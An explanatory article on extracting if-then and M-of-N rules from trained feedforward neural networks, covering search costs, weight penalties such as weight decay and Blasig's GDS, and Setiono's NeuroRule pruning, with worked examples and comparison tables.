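# Extracting rules from neural networks by pruning, penalising and grouping their weights, and why the results were limited

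## What rule extraction is, and why many weights make it hard

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into a readable description, usually a list of if-then rules, that closely matches the network's predictions. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method to 1988. It describes a busy decade of research after that, then a decline, then a revival in recent years as interest in interpreting networks returned.

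Neural networks often predict well, but people can rarely tell by looking at one why it predicts what it does. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that surveys the early methods, lists several uses for a readable version of a network. A doctor can check a diagnostic system before relying on it, and a scientist may find a pattern in the data whose importance nobody had recognised. Some methods produce a readable model directly, such as a decision tree (a branching series of questions), but Craven argues that networks predict better than these methods on some problems.

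### Units, weights and training

A feed-forward neural network consists of simple processing units arranged in layers. The input layer holds the features of a case, such as a patient's answers to yes/no questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The output layer holds the prediction. Between them there may be one or more hidden layers, whose units combine the inputs into intermediate features.

Each connection between two units carries a number, its weight. A unit multiplies every incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and adds one further number of its own, the threshold term (also called the bias). With inputs a₁ to aₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and threshold term θ, the total is

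w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + θ.

The simplest kind of unit outputs 1 if this total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Most networks of the period used a smooth, S-shaped version of that step, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−total), because training needs a function with a slope.

The training program compares the network's outputs with the known answers for a set of examples, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and moves each weight a little in that direction. The standard procedure, backpropagation, finds these directions by working backwards from the error at the output to each hidden unit's share of it. This process doesn't favour weights that a person can read. The usual result, as Craven describes it, is hundreds or thousands of real numbers, in which the effect of one feature depends on the values of others. Hidden units are also hard to interpret because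 they often form a distributed representation, in which each concept is spread over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts.

### Rules, and how to judge them

The simplest kind of rule is the conjunctive rule, which applies when all of its conditions are true, as in "if the patient has a fever and a cough and no rash, predict flu". An M-of-N rule applies when at least M of its N conditions are true. For example, "if at least two of fever, cough and no rash hold, predict flu" is a 2-of-3 rule. It is equivalent to three conjunctive rules, one for each pair of conditions.

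Craven asks for an extracted description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". Fidelity measures that closeness as the share of cases on which the rules agree with the network. It is easily confused with accuracy, the share on which the rules agree with the true answers. If a network sorts 100 patients into sick and healthy and gets 90 right, and the extracted rules agree with it on 95, their fidelity is 95%. Their accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on whether the five disagreements fall on the network's correct answers or on its mistakes. Rules that are more accurate than the network may therefore still describe it poorly.

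Comprehensibility is harder to define. Researchers usually measure it by the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule, according to El Mekkaoui and colleagues. These counts don't show whether the conditions mean anything to the reader, but they do detect the most common failure, a list too long for anyone to read.

There are two broad ways to extract rules. Black-box extraction (also called "pedagogical" or "global") uses only the network's inputs and outputs, and writes rules that link the two directly. Unit-by-unit extraction ("decompositional" or "local") writes rules for each hidden and output unit from that unit's incoming weights, and then combines them. In one of Craven's examples, the output unit is on if any of three hidden units is on. The first hidden unit is on if x₁ and x₂ hold, the second if x₂, x₃ and x₄ hold, and the third if x₅ holds. Substituting these conditions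 into the output unit's rule shows that the network predicts yes if x₁ and x₂ hold, if x₂, x₃ and x₄ hold, or if x₅ holds.

The substitution works only if each hidden unit can be treated as either on or off, with an output near 1 or near 0. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, did not think this was a great restriction, since a small change to the logistic function makes it nearly a step. Craven was less sure, because hidden units in ordinary trained networks often use the values in between. If the assumption holds, the problem reduces to finding, for each unit, which combinations of inputs guarantee that the total is above zero.

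### A unit with five inputs

Craven answers the question for a single unit small enough to do by hand. It has five yes/no inputs, x₁ to x₅, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a threshold term of −9. The output is 1 when

6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 0x₄ − 4x₅ − 9 > 0.

Three conjunctive rules describe the unit completely:

- if x₁ and x₂ and x₃, then the output is 1;
- if x₁ and x₂ and not x₅, then the output is 1;
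- if x₁ and x₃ and not x₅, then the output is 1.

A rule is valid if the output is 1 whatever values the unlisted inputs take. You can check a rule by fixing the listed inputs, adding the threshold term, and seeing how far the remaining inputs could move the total.

| Conditions | Total from the listed inputs and θ | What the other inputs can add | Range of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 6 + 4 + 4 − 9 = 5 | −4 to 0 (from x₄, x₅) | 1 to 5 |
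| x₁, x₂, not x₅ | 6 + 4 + 0 − 9 = 1 | 0 to 4 (from x₃, x₄) | 1 to 5 |
| x₁, x₃, not x₅ | 6 + 4 + 0 − 9 = 1 | 0 to 4 (from x₂, x₄) | 1 to 5 |

The total never falls to zero, so all three rules are valid. (For the middle rule the thesis prints 6 as the most that x₃ and x₄ can add. The weights are 4 and 0, so the right figure is 4, and 4 is what Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, printed when they reused the example a year later.)

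None of the rules stays valid if a condition is removed. If "not x₅" is dropped from the middle rule, x₁ and x₂ at yes still give 1 with the threshold term, but x₅ can now subtract 4, and the total can lie anywhere from −3 to 5. For some cases the output is then 0, and the shortened rule is wrong. The other conditions are needed for the same reason: dropping x₁ from any of the three rules gives a range from −5 to 5, and dropping any other condition gives −3 to 5. Craven calls rules like these maximally general. They are the ones worth finding, since any longer valid rule only adds superfluous conditions to one of them.

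We can see why there are no other rules by starting from the worst case for the output, where x₅ is yes, everything else is no, and the total is −13. Each condition added to a rule raises this worst-case total by the size of the corresponding weight, which is 6 for x₁ and 4 each for x₂, x₃ and "not x₅". A condition on x₄ adds nothing because its weight is zero. A rule is valid exactly when its conditions raise the total by more than 13. Without x₁ they can raise it by at most 12, so every valid rule contains x₁. Since x₁ adds only 6, the rule also needs two of the other three conditions to reach 14. There are three ways to choose those two, hence three rules.

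### The size of the search

With five inputs a person can see all this at a glance, but a program has to search. Towell and Shavlik call the straightforward way to search the subset method. It first tests whether any single incoming connection guarantees that the unit comes on, and writes a rule for each one that does. It then does the same for pairs of connections, triples, and so on up to the full set. Finally, it deletes every rule that a shorter one already covers.

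In a conjunctive rule, each feature can appear as a "yes" condition, appear as a "no" condition, or be absent. A unit with n features therefore has 3ⁿ candidate rules, counting the empty one. Craven's unit has 243, and a unit with twenty inputs has about 3.5 billion.

Knowing the signs of the weights reduces the number of candidate rules for a unit from 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ. If a weight is positive, a yes on that input can only push the total up, so a rule for when the unit is on never needs that input to be no. If the weight is negative, the rule never needs the input to be yes. Each feature is therefore either left out of the rule or included with its one useful value, which gives two options instead of three. This reduction is an advantage of searching unit by unit. In a network with hidden layers, the same feature can push the output up through one hidden unit and down through another, so a search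 over the whole network generally cannot fix the signs in advance and has to consider all 3ⁿ candidates.

The count also falls if one refuses to consider rules with more than k conditions. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i things out of n. With unknown signs there are C(n, i) · 2ⁱ rules of exactly i conditions, because each of the i chosen features can appear as a yes or a no, and a search capped at k conditions has to cover

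C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) · 2 + C(n, 2) · 2² + … + C(n, k) · 2ᵏ

candidates. With known signs the powers of two drop out, leaving C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k). The table gives the numbers for a cap of four.

| Inputs | All rules, signs unknown (3ⁿ) | All rules, signs known (2ⁿ) | At most 4 conditions, signs unknown | At most 4 conditions, signs known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 32 | 211 | 31 |
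| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 4,521 | 386 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 1,048,576 | 87,441 | 6,196 |
| 50 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3,846,601 | 251,176 |

Fifty incoming connections were not unusual even in the small networks of 1990, and a full search over them was infeasible with or without the signs. Towell and Shavlik's earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, states that the combinatorics make the exhaustive version of the method impossible to implement. The counts in the capped columns grow only as a power of n for a fixed k, but they grow exponentially in k, and nobody knows beforehand how large k has to be.

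### Capping the length of the rules

Saito and Nakano, whose 1988 system for medical diagnosis was among the first to extract rules, searched over the network as a whole. They set separate limits on the number of "yes" conditions and the number of "no" conditions in a rule, and skipped any combination of conditions that did not occur together in the training data. Craven reports that they tested each candidate rule by running the network twice. In the first run, they set the inputs that the rule requires to be "yes" to 1 and all others to 0. In the second, they also set the inputs that the rule requires to be "no" to 1. They accepted the rule if the network predicted the class in the first run but not in the second.

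This test can accept false rules because of the cap. Suppose Craven's unit had a sixth input, x₆, with a weight of −4, and each rule could have only one "no" condition. The candidate "x₁ and x₂ and not x₅" would pass, with a total of 1 in the first run and −3 in the second. But the rule is wrong, because a case that satisfies it with x₃ at no and x₆ at yes also gives −3. The test misses this because neither run sets x₆ to 1, and the correct rule would have to exclude x₆ as well, which takes two "no" conditions.

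The cap did not keep the output short either. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule but, according to Towell and Shavlik, still extracted more than 400 rules for just one of their network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik concluded that the method "may drown researchers in a sea of rules".

Gallant's method, published in 1993, also limits the depth of the search but tests candidate rules more carefully. It fixes the inputs that the rule mentions and lets every other input range over all its possible values. It then computes the interval in which each unit's output must lie, layer by layer. For a single unit, this is the calculation in the table of Craven's three rules. A rule that passes is certain to be valid. But the extracted rules are less general than they could be, because beyond the first hidden layer the method treats the hidden units as if they varied independently,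 and usually they do not. Suppose one hidden unit is on exactly when x₁ is yes, another is on exactly when x₁ is no, and an output unit comes on if either of them does. The output is always on. But if x₁ is unspecified, the interval calculation allows for both hidden units being off at once, so it cannot confirm that the output is always on. The extracted rules then include unnecessary conditions, which make them longer, and a depth-limited search is worst at finding long rules.

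Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, applied a method called KT to single-layer and multi-layer networks and tested it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. Fu looked for both confirming rules, which give conditions that establish a conclusion, and disconfirming rules, which give conditions that rule it out. Craven notes that KT, too, limited the number of conditions to keep the search manageable. In a later review, *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, Hailesilassie (2016) still classes KT's computational complexity as exponential.

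Craven's unit shows how arbitrary the effect of a cap can be. Its three confirming rules each have three conditions. Its four disconfirming rules have only one or two: the output is 0 if x₁ is no, if x₂ and x₃ are both no, if x₅ is yes and x₂ is no, or if x₅ is yes and x₃ is no. A search capped at two conditions would find all the disconfirming rules but none of the confirming ones, and its output would not show that any were missing.

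Towell and Shavlik also complained, on practical grounds, that a cap that strikes a reasonable balance on one problem may be badly wrong on the next, and that some problems need long rules. For one of the two molecular biology problems they worked with, existing expert knowledge suggested that even the smallest safe cap could mean examining more than 100,000 sets of connections.

So in their own version of the subset method, they limited the number of rules instead of their length. For each unit, the program finds a limited number of sets of positive weights that together are large enough to turn the unit on. For each set, it looks for small sets of negative weights that would cancel the surplus over the threshold. It then writes a rule that requires every input in the positive set to be on and at least one input in each cancelling set to be off. In Craven's unit, x₁ and x₂ contribute 10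 against a threshold of 9. x₅ alone can cancel the surplus of 1, so the rule is "x₁ and x₂ and not x₅". With the limits they chose, the method returned about 300 rules on each of the two biology problems. They add that a more faithful copy of the network would generally need many more.

### Ordering the search by weight

None of these limits uses the sizes of the weights. In Craven's unit, x₁ has the largest weight, but x₁ alone raises the worst case by only 6, and a rule needs to raise it by more than 13. No other single condition raises it further, so one test rules out all five one-condition rules. The strongest pair raises it by 10, so a second test rules out all ten pairs. In 1994, Sethi and Yoo used this in a search procedure that sorted the inputs by the size of their weights and skipped every candidate already ruled out by the failure of a stronger one.

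The saving is real, but it does not change the nature of the problem. By Craven's account, Sethi and Yoo showed that the number of candidates their search visits is of the order of

√(2n/π) · 2ⁿ/n,

which is very nearly the number of ways to choose half of n things. For twenty inputs that is about 185,000 in place of 1,048,576, fewer by a factor of between five and six. For fifty inputs the factor is about nine, and what remains is of the order of 10¹⁴. The factor grows only with the square root of n while the search itself almost doubles with each additional weight. Nor could a cleverer ordering do much better in the worst case, because for some units the correct list of conjunctive rules is itself about that long.

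### Fewer weights, or richer rules

The search grows exponentially with a unit's fan-in, the number of connections with non-zero weight that enter it, so one remedy is to reduce the fan-in. The input x₄ in Craven's example has a weight of zero and appears in no rule, so the search can ignore it and consider 16 candidates instead of 32. A training method or a round of pruning that reduced a unit's non-zero weights from fifty to ten would cut the signed search from 10¹⁵ candidates to about a thousand.

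It also helps if the surviving weights take only a few distinct values, because inputs with equal weights are interchangeable. Twenty equal weights have more than a million subsets, but the total depends only on how many of the twenty conditions hold, which has just 21 possible values (0 to 20).

The other remedy leaves the weights alone and changes the language of the rules. Craven's three conjunctive rules all contain x₁, together with two conditions out of the same three. One line says as much:

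if x₁ and at least 2 of {x₂, x₃, not x₅}, then the output is 1.

Towell and Shavlik noticed the same pattern in the output of their subset search. For a unit with three equal positive weights and one negative weight of the same size, the search produced four rules that together meant "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E} then A". This led them to a method that extracts M-of-N rules directly from groups of similar weights.

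Allowing M-of-N rules gives a method more candidates to search than conjunctive rules alone. Each choice of N conditions allows N possible values of M, so there are 2n · 3ⁿ⁻¹ possible M-of-N rules over n features. For ten inputs, Alexander and Mozer, who also extracted rules unit by unit, count 393,660 M-of-N rules, against 59,049 conjunctive rules. M-of-N rules shorten the list a person has to read, but they don't by themselves shorten the search. To shorten the search, a method must use the weights to go more or less straight to the right rule, which is easiest when the weights already fall into groups, as the three weights of size 4 do in Craven's unit.

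## Penalties that push weights to zero or to a few fixed values

Ordinary training changes a weight only if the change reduces the error on the examples. A connection that makes no difference to the error keeps roughly the random value it started with, and it still counts towards the fan-in of its unit. To get rid of such connections, researchers gave the training program a second quantity to minimise along with the error:

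total cost = E + λ · P.

Here E is the training error, P is a penalty term that grows as the weights move away from the values one would like them to have, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Each training step then changes a weight w by

Δw = −η · (∂E/∂w + λ · ∂P/∂w),

where η is the size of the step. The first part of the bracket is the ordinary correction. The second is a pull that doesn't depend on the examples at all. If a weight has no effect on the error, only the pull remains and the weight shrinks. A useful weight settles where the pull and the correction balance.

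### Three ways to pull a weight towards zero

The shape of a penalty determines which weights it pulls hardest. The table compares three common penalties for a small weight and a large weight, without the factor λ.

| Penalty on one weight | Formula | Gradient | Pull at w = 0.1 | Pull at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (weight decay) | w² | 2w | 0.2 | 4 |
| Absolute value (Ishikawa's "forgetting") | \|w\| | +1 or −1, the sign of w | 1 | 1 |
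| Saturating (weight elimination) | w²/(1 + w²) | 2w/(1 + w²)² | about 0.20 | 0.16 |

Weight decay, which Hinton and Le Cun each proposed in 1987, removes a fixed fraction of every weight at every step. Reed and Marks (1999), in their textbook *Neural Smithing*, write it as an extra term −βw in the update and recommend it as a simple way to get some of the benefits of pruning. If β is 0.002, a useless weight shrinks to about 14% of its original value after a thousand steps. It never reaches zero, so someone still has to choose a cut-off below which a weight counts as absent. Weight decay also subtracts the most from large weights, which are usually the ones a rule depends on.

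Weight decay can improve a network's predictions. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, proved that in a linear network it selects, from the sets of weights that solve the problem, the one with the smallest sum of squares. They also proved that at the right strength it suppresses some of the noise in the training answers. But the set with the smallest sum of squares is often not the one with the most zeros. Suppose two inputs always agree, and the unit needs a combined weight of 2 from them. Two weights of 1 have a sum of squares of 2, while a single weight of 2 has a square of 4. Weight decay therefore splits the weight between both connections, although a rule would need only one.

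The absolute-value penalty is 2 either way, so it doesn't favour sharing. It pulls equally hard on weights of every size. With ηλ again at 0.001, a useless weight of 0.1 reaches zero in a hundred steps, and it stays there as long as the examples push it away with a force smaller than λ. (Since the steps have a fixed size, the weight may in practice flicker within one step of zero.) The penalty also keeps pulling on the useful weights, so they all end up somewhat smaller than the values that fit the data best.

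The saturating penalty pushes large weights only weakly towards zero. Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman gave the first detailed account of it in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, four years after Rumelhart had proposed the idea. The push is strongest, at about 0.65, on a weight of 0.58, and falls below 0.01 on a weight of 6. The penalty on a large weight levels off at 1, so the sum over the network is close to the number of weights that are clearly not zero. For the two inputs that always agree, two weights of 1 now give a total penalty of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while a single weight of 2 gives 0.8, so deleting one weight and doubling the other lowers the penalty.

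The user chooses a scale w₀ that determines which weights count as large, since the full formula uses w/w₀ in place of w. If the combined weight is less than about 1.1 times w₀, an even split still gives the lowest penalty. If w₀ is very large, every weight is small by comparison and the penalty turns back into weight decay.

Weigend and colleagues trained a network with 61 inputs and five hidden units to predict the next day's exchange rate between the German mark and the dollar. The penalty removed all but one or two hidden units, because the weights from the hidden units to the outputs were large enough for it to count weights rather than act like weight decay. But the weights from the inputs to the surviving hidden units stayed in the range where the penalty does act like weight decay. They were so small that the hidden units' outputs lay between −0.4 and 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1,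 and a linear network predicted about as well. This did not harm the forecasts, and the sizes of the weights gave some idea of which inputs mattered. However, a hidden unit that stays in the middle of its range is neither on nor off, so rules cannot be extracted from it by the unit-by-unit method.

### Setiono's two-part penalty

Rudy Setiono's methods, which extract rules after deleting connections, combined the saturating and the quadratic penalty. As Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, give the formula, with the sums running over all weights in both layers, it is

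P = ε₁ · Σ βw²/(1 + βw²) + ε₂ · Σ w².

The constant β corresponds to 1/w₀², and ε₁ and ε₂ replace λ. In *A Penalty-Function Approach for Pruning Feedforward Neural Networks*, Setiono (1997) uses the first part of the penalty to discourage unnecessary connections and the second to keep the remaining weights from growing too large.

For example, with β = 1, ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.001, the first part of the penalty pulls a weight of 0.1 towards zero with a force of about 0.02, and the second part adds only 0.0002. For a weight of 10, the first part contributes about 0.0002 and the second 0.02. Without the second part, almost nothing would stop large weights from growing, because the error function that Lu and colleagues used keeps falling slightly as weights grow, even on cases that the network already gets right. Large weights would also interfere with pruning. Their test for deleting an input's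 connection multiplies its weight by the weights leading out of the hidden unit, so if those are huge, even a negligible connection appears important.

After such training, the size of a connection's weight should show whether the connection is relevant. In *NeuroLinear*, Setiono and Liu trained a network with this penalty to diagnose heart disease, then pruned it from 108 connections to 10.

### Ishikawa's structural learning with forgetting

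Unit-by-unit extraction needs units with a small fan-in and hidden units that are close to on or off. Ishikawa and Yamamoto (1994), in *Discovery of Rules and Generalization by Structural Learning of Neural Networks*, attributed the difficulty of finding rules after ordinary backpropagation to uninterpretable hidden units. Masumi Ishikawa's method, described in *Structural learning with forgetting* (1996), addresses the two requirements in successive stages.

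The first stage is forgetting. The program trains the network with the absolute-value penalty, so that unneeded connections fade and a rough skeleton remains. In the second stage it keeps that penalty and adds another, this time on the outputs of the hidden units:

c · Σ min(h, 1 − h),

where h is the output of a hidden unit, between 0 and 1, and c sets the strength. The penalty is zero if h is exactly 0 or 1 and largest at one half. It pushes an output of 0.3 down towards 0 and one of 0.7 up towards 1. This breaks up distributed representations that rely on values in between.

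By now the surviving weights are too small, and the network's error is higher than it would be after ordinary training. The third stage, selective forgetting, therefore applies the absolute-value penalty only to weights below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the pull is still 1 on a weight of 0.1 but drops to 0 on a weight of 2. The large weights can then grow back to the size that fits the data, while the small ones stay near zero. The penalty on the hidden units still applies.

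Ishikawa's *1996 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* (KAKEN, 1996) gives results on two standard data sets. For 150 irises of three species, three rules using at most three attributes each explained 148 flowers. For 215 patients whose thyroid function was normal, too low or too high, four rules with two inputs each explained every case. On both data sets, the rules made fewer mistakes than those from C4.5, a program that learns decision trees directly from data, or from Fu's KT. These counts cover the complete data sets, so they show how compactly the rules summarise known cases but give little evidence of how well they classify new ones. They also measure accuracy, not fidelity to the network. The report adds that results were not yet good enough on data with continuous inputs and outputs, or with a mixture of continuous and discrete inputs.

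Ishikawa (2000) later developed the method into "successive regularization", which produces a few dominant rules first and leaves less important rules and exceptions to later stages. In one test, on a standard data set of edible and poisonous mushrooms, a single rule with four conditions classified 99.4% of the mushrooms correctly. Reaching 100% took three rules with a total of 24 conditions, so most of the full description was needed only for the last 0.6% of cases. The shorter description may be preferable for understanding the data, but probably not for deciding which mushrooms are safe to eat.

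The stages didn't always work well. *Extracting Classification Rules using Modified Structural Learning with Forgetting* proposed changes to speed up the forgetting and to suppress wastefully distributed hidden units without restoring connections that had already decayed.

### Weights of −6, 0 and 6

All these penalties let the surviving weights take any value, so extracting rules still requires a search for the combinations of inputs that turn a unit on. Blasig's *GDS* (gradient descent symbolic rule generation) removed the search by choosing the surviving values in advance. Its penalty drives every weight towards −6, 0 or 6, and every threshold term towards an odd multiple of 3, such as −9, −3 or 3.

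Take a unit with five yes/no inputs, weights 6, 6, 6, 0 and −6, and a threshold term of −9. Its total is

6x₁ + 6x₂ + 6x₃ − 6x₅ − 9.

Each of the conditions x₁, x₂, x₃ and "not x₅" adds 6 to the total when it is true. If none of them holds the total is −15, and as more of them become true it rises to −9, −3, 3 and 9. It turns positive with the third condition, whichever three they are, so the unit is equivalent to one rule:

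if at least 3 of {x₁, x₂, x₃, not x₅}, then the output is 1.

In general, if q of the non-zero weights are negative and the threshold term is b, the unit turns on when at least M of its conditions hold, where M = q + (3 − b)/6. Here M = 1 + 12/6 = 3. This formula gives the rule directly from the weights, however many inputs there are.

The odd multiples of 3 also make the unit behave like a switch. The weighted inputs always add up to a multiple of 6, so adding an odd multiple of 3 keeps the total at least 3 away from zero. Blasig's units use the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that ranges from −1 to 1. At totals of 3 and −3, its output is within about half a percent of these limits, so treating the unit as either on or off changes its output very little.

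These weights are those of Craven's five-input unit, rounded to the nearest permitted value. Rounding changes the unit's output in two of the 32 possible cases. Craven's unit required x₁, but in the rounded unit x₂, x₃ and "not x₅" are enough without it. Blasig therefore applies the penalty during training, when the rest of the network can still adapt. With an extra hidden unit for "at least 2 of {x₂, x₃, not x₅}", weights of −6, 0 and 6 can represent Craven's rule exactly. Blasig notes that one sufficiently large hidden layer is enough for any function of yes/no inputs.

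The penalty terms for a threshold term b and a weight w are

- for b: |3 − |b||;
- for w: |w| if |w| is below a boundary Θ, and |6 − |w|| otherwise.

A weight below the boundary drifts towards zero, and one above it towards 6 or −6. The penalty on b pushes it only towards 3 or −3, because large threshold terms can slow or block learning. Where a unit needs a larger odd multiple of 3, extra inputs fixed at 1, with weights of −6, 0 or 6, supply the difference. Training starts with weights between −0.5 and 0.5 and Θ at 1.5, so at first every weight is pulled towards zero and only those that the examples strongly support cross the boundary. About every 100 training examples, the program lowers Θ by half a percent, so that weaker weights can cross once the unneeded ones have decayed. To determine when to stop, the program rounds all weights to their permitted values and tests the resulting rules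 on examples held back from training.

Blasig tested the method on recognising the boundaries in DNA between exons (the stretches that cells keep when they process a gene's message) and introns (the stretches they cut out). The network received 30 letters of the sequence on each side of a position. It started with 240 inputs, 20 hidden units and about 5,000 adjustable numbers, and after training only 61 weights and three hidden units were left. One of these units turns on when at least four of the five letters after the position match the pattern G, T, A, any letter, G. This unit must be on in the rule for an exon-to-intron boundary and off in the rule for an intron-to-exon boundary.

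| Method | Error on the DNA task |
|---|---|
| KBANN (a network that starts from expert rules) | 6.32% |
| Blasig's GDS | 6.75% |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 6.77% |
| ID3 (a decision-tree program) | 10.56% |

Restricting the weights to three values did no harm on this task and greatly reduced the amount of searching. If nearly all of the 61 weights feed the three hidden units, each unit has close to twenty inputs, and the subset method would still have to search hundreds of thousands of candidates per unit.

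### Weights of −1, 0 and 1

Tchoumatchenko and Ganascia (1994), in *A Bayesian Framework to Integrate Symbolic and Neural Learning*, interpreted such penalties statistically, as expressing how probable one thinks each value of a weight is before seeing the data. Weight decay corresponds to a bell curve around zero, and a penalty that favours three values corresponds to a curve with three peaks. Tchoumatchenko and Ganascia put the peaks at −1, 0 and 1, and tested their method on predicting how a protein chain folds locally.

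The rules they extracted are looser than Blasig's. As Craven describes the method, it produces one majority-vote rule for each class, listing conditions that count as evidence for or against the class. A new case goes to the class whose rule has the most conditions satisfied. For a single unit, an input with weight 1 is evidence for the class, an input with weight −1 is evidence against it, and an input with weight 0 is left out. With hidden units, the method uses the signs of the weights along each path from an input to the class. Two positive weights make the input evidence for the class, and a positive and a negative weight make it evidence against.

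Craven objects that this gives only a rough picture when an input makes the class more likely through one hidden unit and less likely through another. Suppose one hidden unit turns on when x₁ is yes and x₂ is no, another turns on when x₁ is no and x₂ is yes, and the class unit turns on when either hidden unit does. The path from x₁ is positive through the first hidden unit and negative through the second, and the reverse is true for x₂. Both inputs look neutral if only the signs are considered, even though they alone determine the prediction. Blasig's translation represents this network correctly because it writes a separate rule for each hidden unit.

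### What the penalties cost

The strength of the penalty, λ, is hard to set. If it is too small it has no effect, and if it is too large it drives every weight to zero. Weigend and colleagues warn that a value that suits an easy problem may be too large for a hard one, and that the right value can change during training. Their program starts with λ at zero and adjusts it after each pass through the examples. It adds a few millionths while the error is falling or already below a target, subtracts the same amount if the error has risen, and cuts λ by a tenth if the error is also above its long-run average. Blasig, who calls the choice of λ critical, used a similar scheme. With such schemes, the user has to choose the target error instead of λ. Blasig suggests a target slightly above the error that a network without a penalty can reach, but the user may have to train such a network first to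 find that error.

These penalties can also reduce accuracy. Lu and colleagues report that, with their penalty, larger values of ε₁ and ε₂ let them remove more weights but make the network less accurate. In Blasig's second experiment, the network had to predict from 14 economic time series whether German interest rates would rise or fall over the next six months. The penalty set 90% of the weights to zero and left three hidden units. The error was 25%, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network, but the test set contained only about 45 months, so the difference amounts to two or three wrong predictions.

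The rules from that network were short, but it is not obvious what an economist would do with them. One of them predicts falling rates if at least three of these four conditions hold:

- the business climate estimate rose by less than 1.76%;
- treasury bonds yielded more than 7.36% eleven months ago;
- treasury bonds yielded more than 8.2% twelve months ago;
- foreign investments rose by less than 60 million marks.

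Otherwise it predicts rising rates. Where the rules contradict each other, a majority vote decides.

Blasig also concedes that a network of smooth units can compute some functions that a same-sized network of on/off units cannot. If training can't reduce the error and the penalty together, the problem may need a different kind of rule. Soft weight-sharing is less rigid than fixing the values at −6, 0 and 6, because training also adjusts the values that the weights cluster around.

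A more basic problem is that a small weight need not be an unimportant one. Consider a unit with the total

10x₁ + 10x₂ + x₃ − 20.5.

The weight of x₃ is a tenth of the others, but x₁ and x₂ together reach only −0.5, so the unit comes on only if x₃ is yes as well. If x₃ were removed, the unit would never come on. A weight's size also depends on the units of its input. In Setiono and Liu's heart-disease network, the weight on resting blood pressure is −1.35. They had rescaled the pressures from a range of 94 to 200 to a range of 0 to 1. On the original scale, a weight of about −0.013 would have the same effect and would look like an obvious candidate for deletion.

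In a network with hidden layers, the effect of a connection also depends on the weights that follow it. A weight of 0.1 into a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is 10 can move the output more than a weight of 1 into a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is 0.5. Lu and colleagues' deletion test therefore uses the product of the two weights, which is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

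## Pruning a trained network and reading rules from what is left

Penalties leave many weights near zero, but a program still has to decide which of them to delete and then turn the rest into rules. NeuroRule, which Lu and colleagues presented at a database conference in 1995, does both. They wanted rules that a database user could run as queries, so the rules had to be explicit and mention only a few attributes. The program works in six steps:

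1. It trains a network with one hidden layer, using the two-part penalty on the weights.
2. It deletes connections that barely affect the outputs, retrains the network, and repeats this as long as the accuracy stays above a chosen floor.
3. It groups the outputs of each remaining hidden unit into a few clusters and replaces each output by the average of its cluster.
4. It writes rules that give the class in terms of these averages.
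5. It writes rules that give the averages in terms of the inputs.
6. It substitutes the second set of rules into the first.

The last three steps are unit-by-unit extraction, except that a hidden unit can have three or four settings instead of on and off. Blasig had to make the hidden units behave like switches during training, whereas Lu and colleagues let them take any value and rounded the values afterwards.

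### When a weight can be deleted

NeuroRule's hidden units use the hyperbolic tangent, like Blasig's, and its output units use the logistic function. Each class has its own output unit, with a target of 1 for cases in that class and 0 for all others. Lu and colleagues count a case as correctly classified if every output is within η₁ of its target, where η₁ is less than 0.5. The output for the correct class is then above one half and the others are below it. A deletion keeps them on the correct side of one half if it moves no output by more than η₂, where η₁ + η₂ is less than 0.5. For example, if η₁ is 0.35, the output for the correct class is at least 0.65, so it can fall by 0.1 and still be above one half.

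Suppose the program deletes a connection with weight w from an input to a hidden unit, and the hidden unit feeds an output unit through a weight v. The effect is limited at each stage:

- The hidden unit's total changes by at most |w|, because the input is 0 or 1.
- The hidden unit's output also changes by at most |w|, because the slope of the hyperbolic tangent is never more than 1.
- The output unit's total changes by at most |v · w|.
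- The slope of the logistic function is S(1 − S), where S is its value. This is largest at S = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so the final output changes by at most |v · w|/4.

The change is therefore no more than η₂ if

|v · w| ≤ 4η₂.

With several output units, this must hold for every v that leads out of the hidden unit. A connection from a hidden unit to an output unit can be deleted if |v| ≤ 4η₂, since deleting it changes the output unit's total by at most |v|. If η₂ is 0.1, the limit is 0.4.

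This argument covers only one deletion at a time. For example, an output of 0.65 that classifies a case correctly corresponds to a total of about 0.62. Deleting a connection with a product of 0.4 lowers the total to 0.22 at worst and the output to 0.55, so the classification is still right. Deleting a second such connection can lower the total to −0.18 and the output to 0.45, which makes the classification wrong. NeuroRule nevertheless deletes all the connections that pass the test in one round. If none passes, it deletes the input connection with the smallest product anyway. It therefore has to retrain after each round, so that the remaining weights can make up for the missing ones, and then check the accuracy again. Pruning stops when the accuracy falls below a set floor.

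When Setiono introduced the penalty, he tested it on standard artificial problems such as parity (deciding whether the number of ones in the input is odd). Many of his pruned networks had fewer connections than those earlier researchers had reported.

Goh and Abidi (1999), in *Re-visiting Backpropagation Network Optimization*, noticed that the limit is four times as high if the hidden units are logistic too, because their slope is then also at most 1/4. The condition becomes |v · w| ≤ 16η₂. On two small data sets, with 24 and 625 cases, networks with logistic hidden units lost more of their input connections, but not four times as many. Goh and Abidi attributed the difference to the randomness of training.

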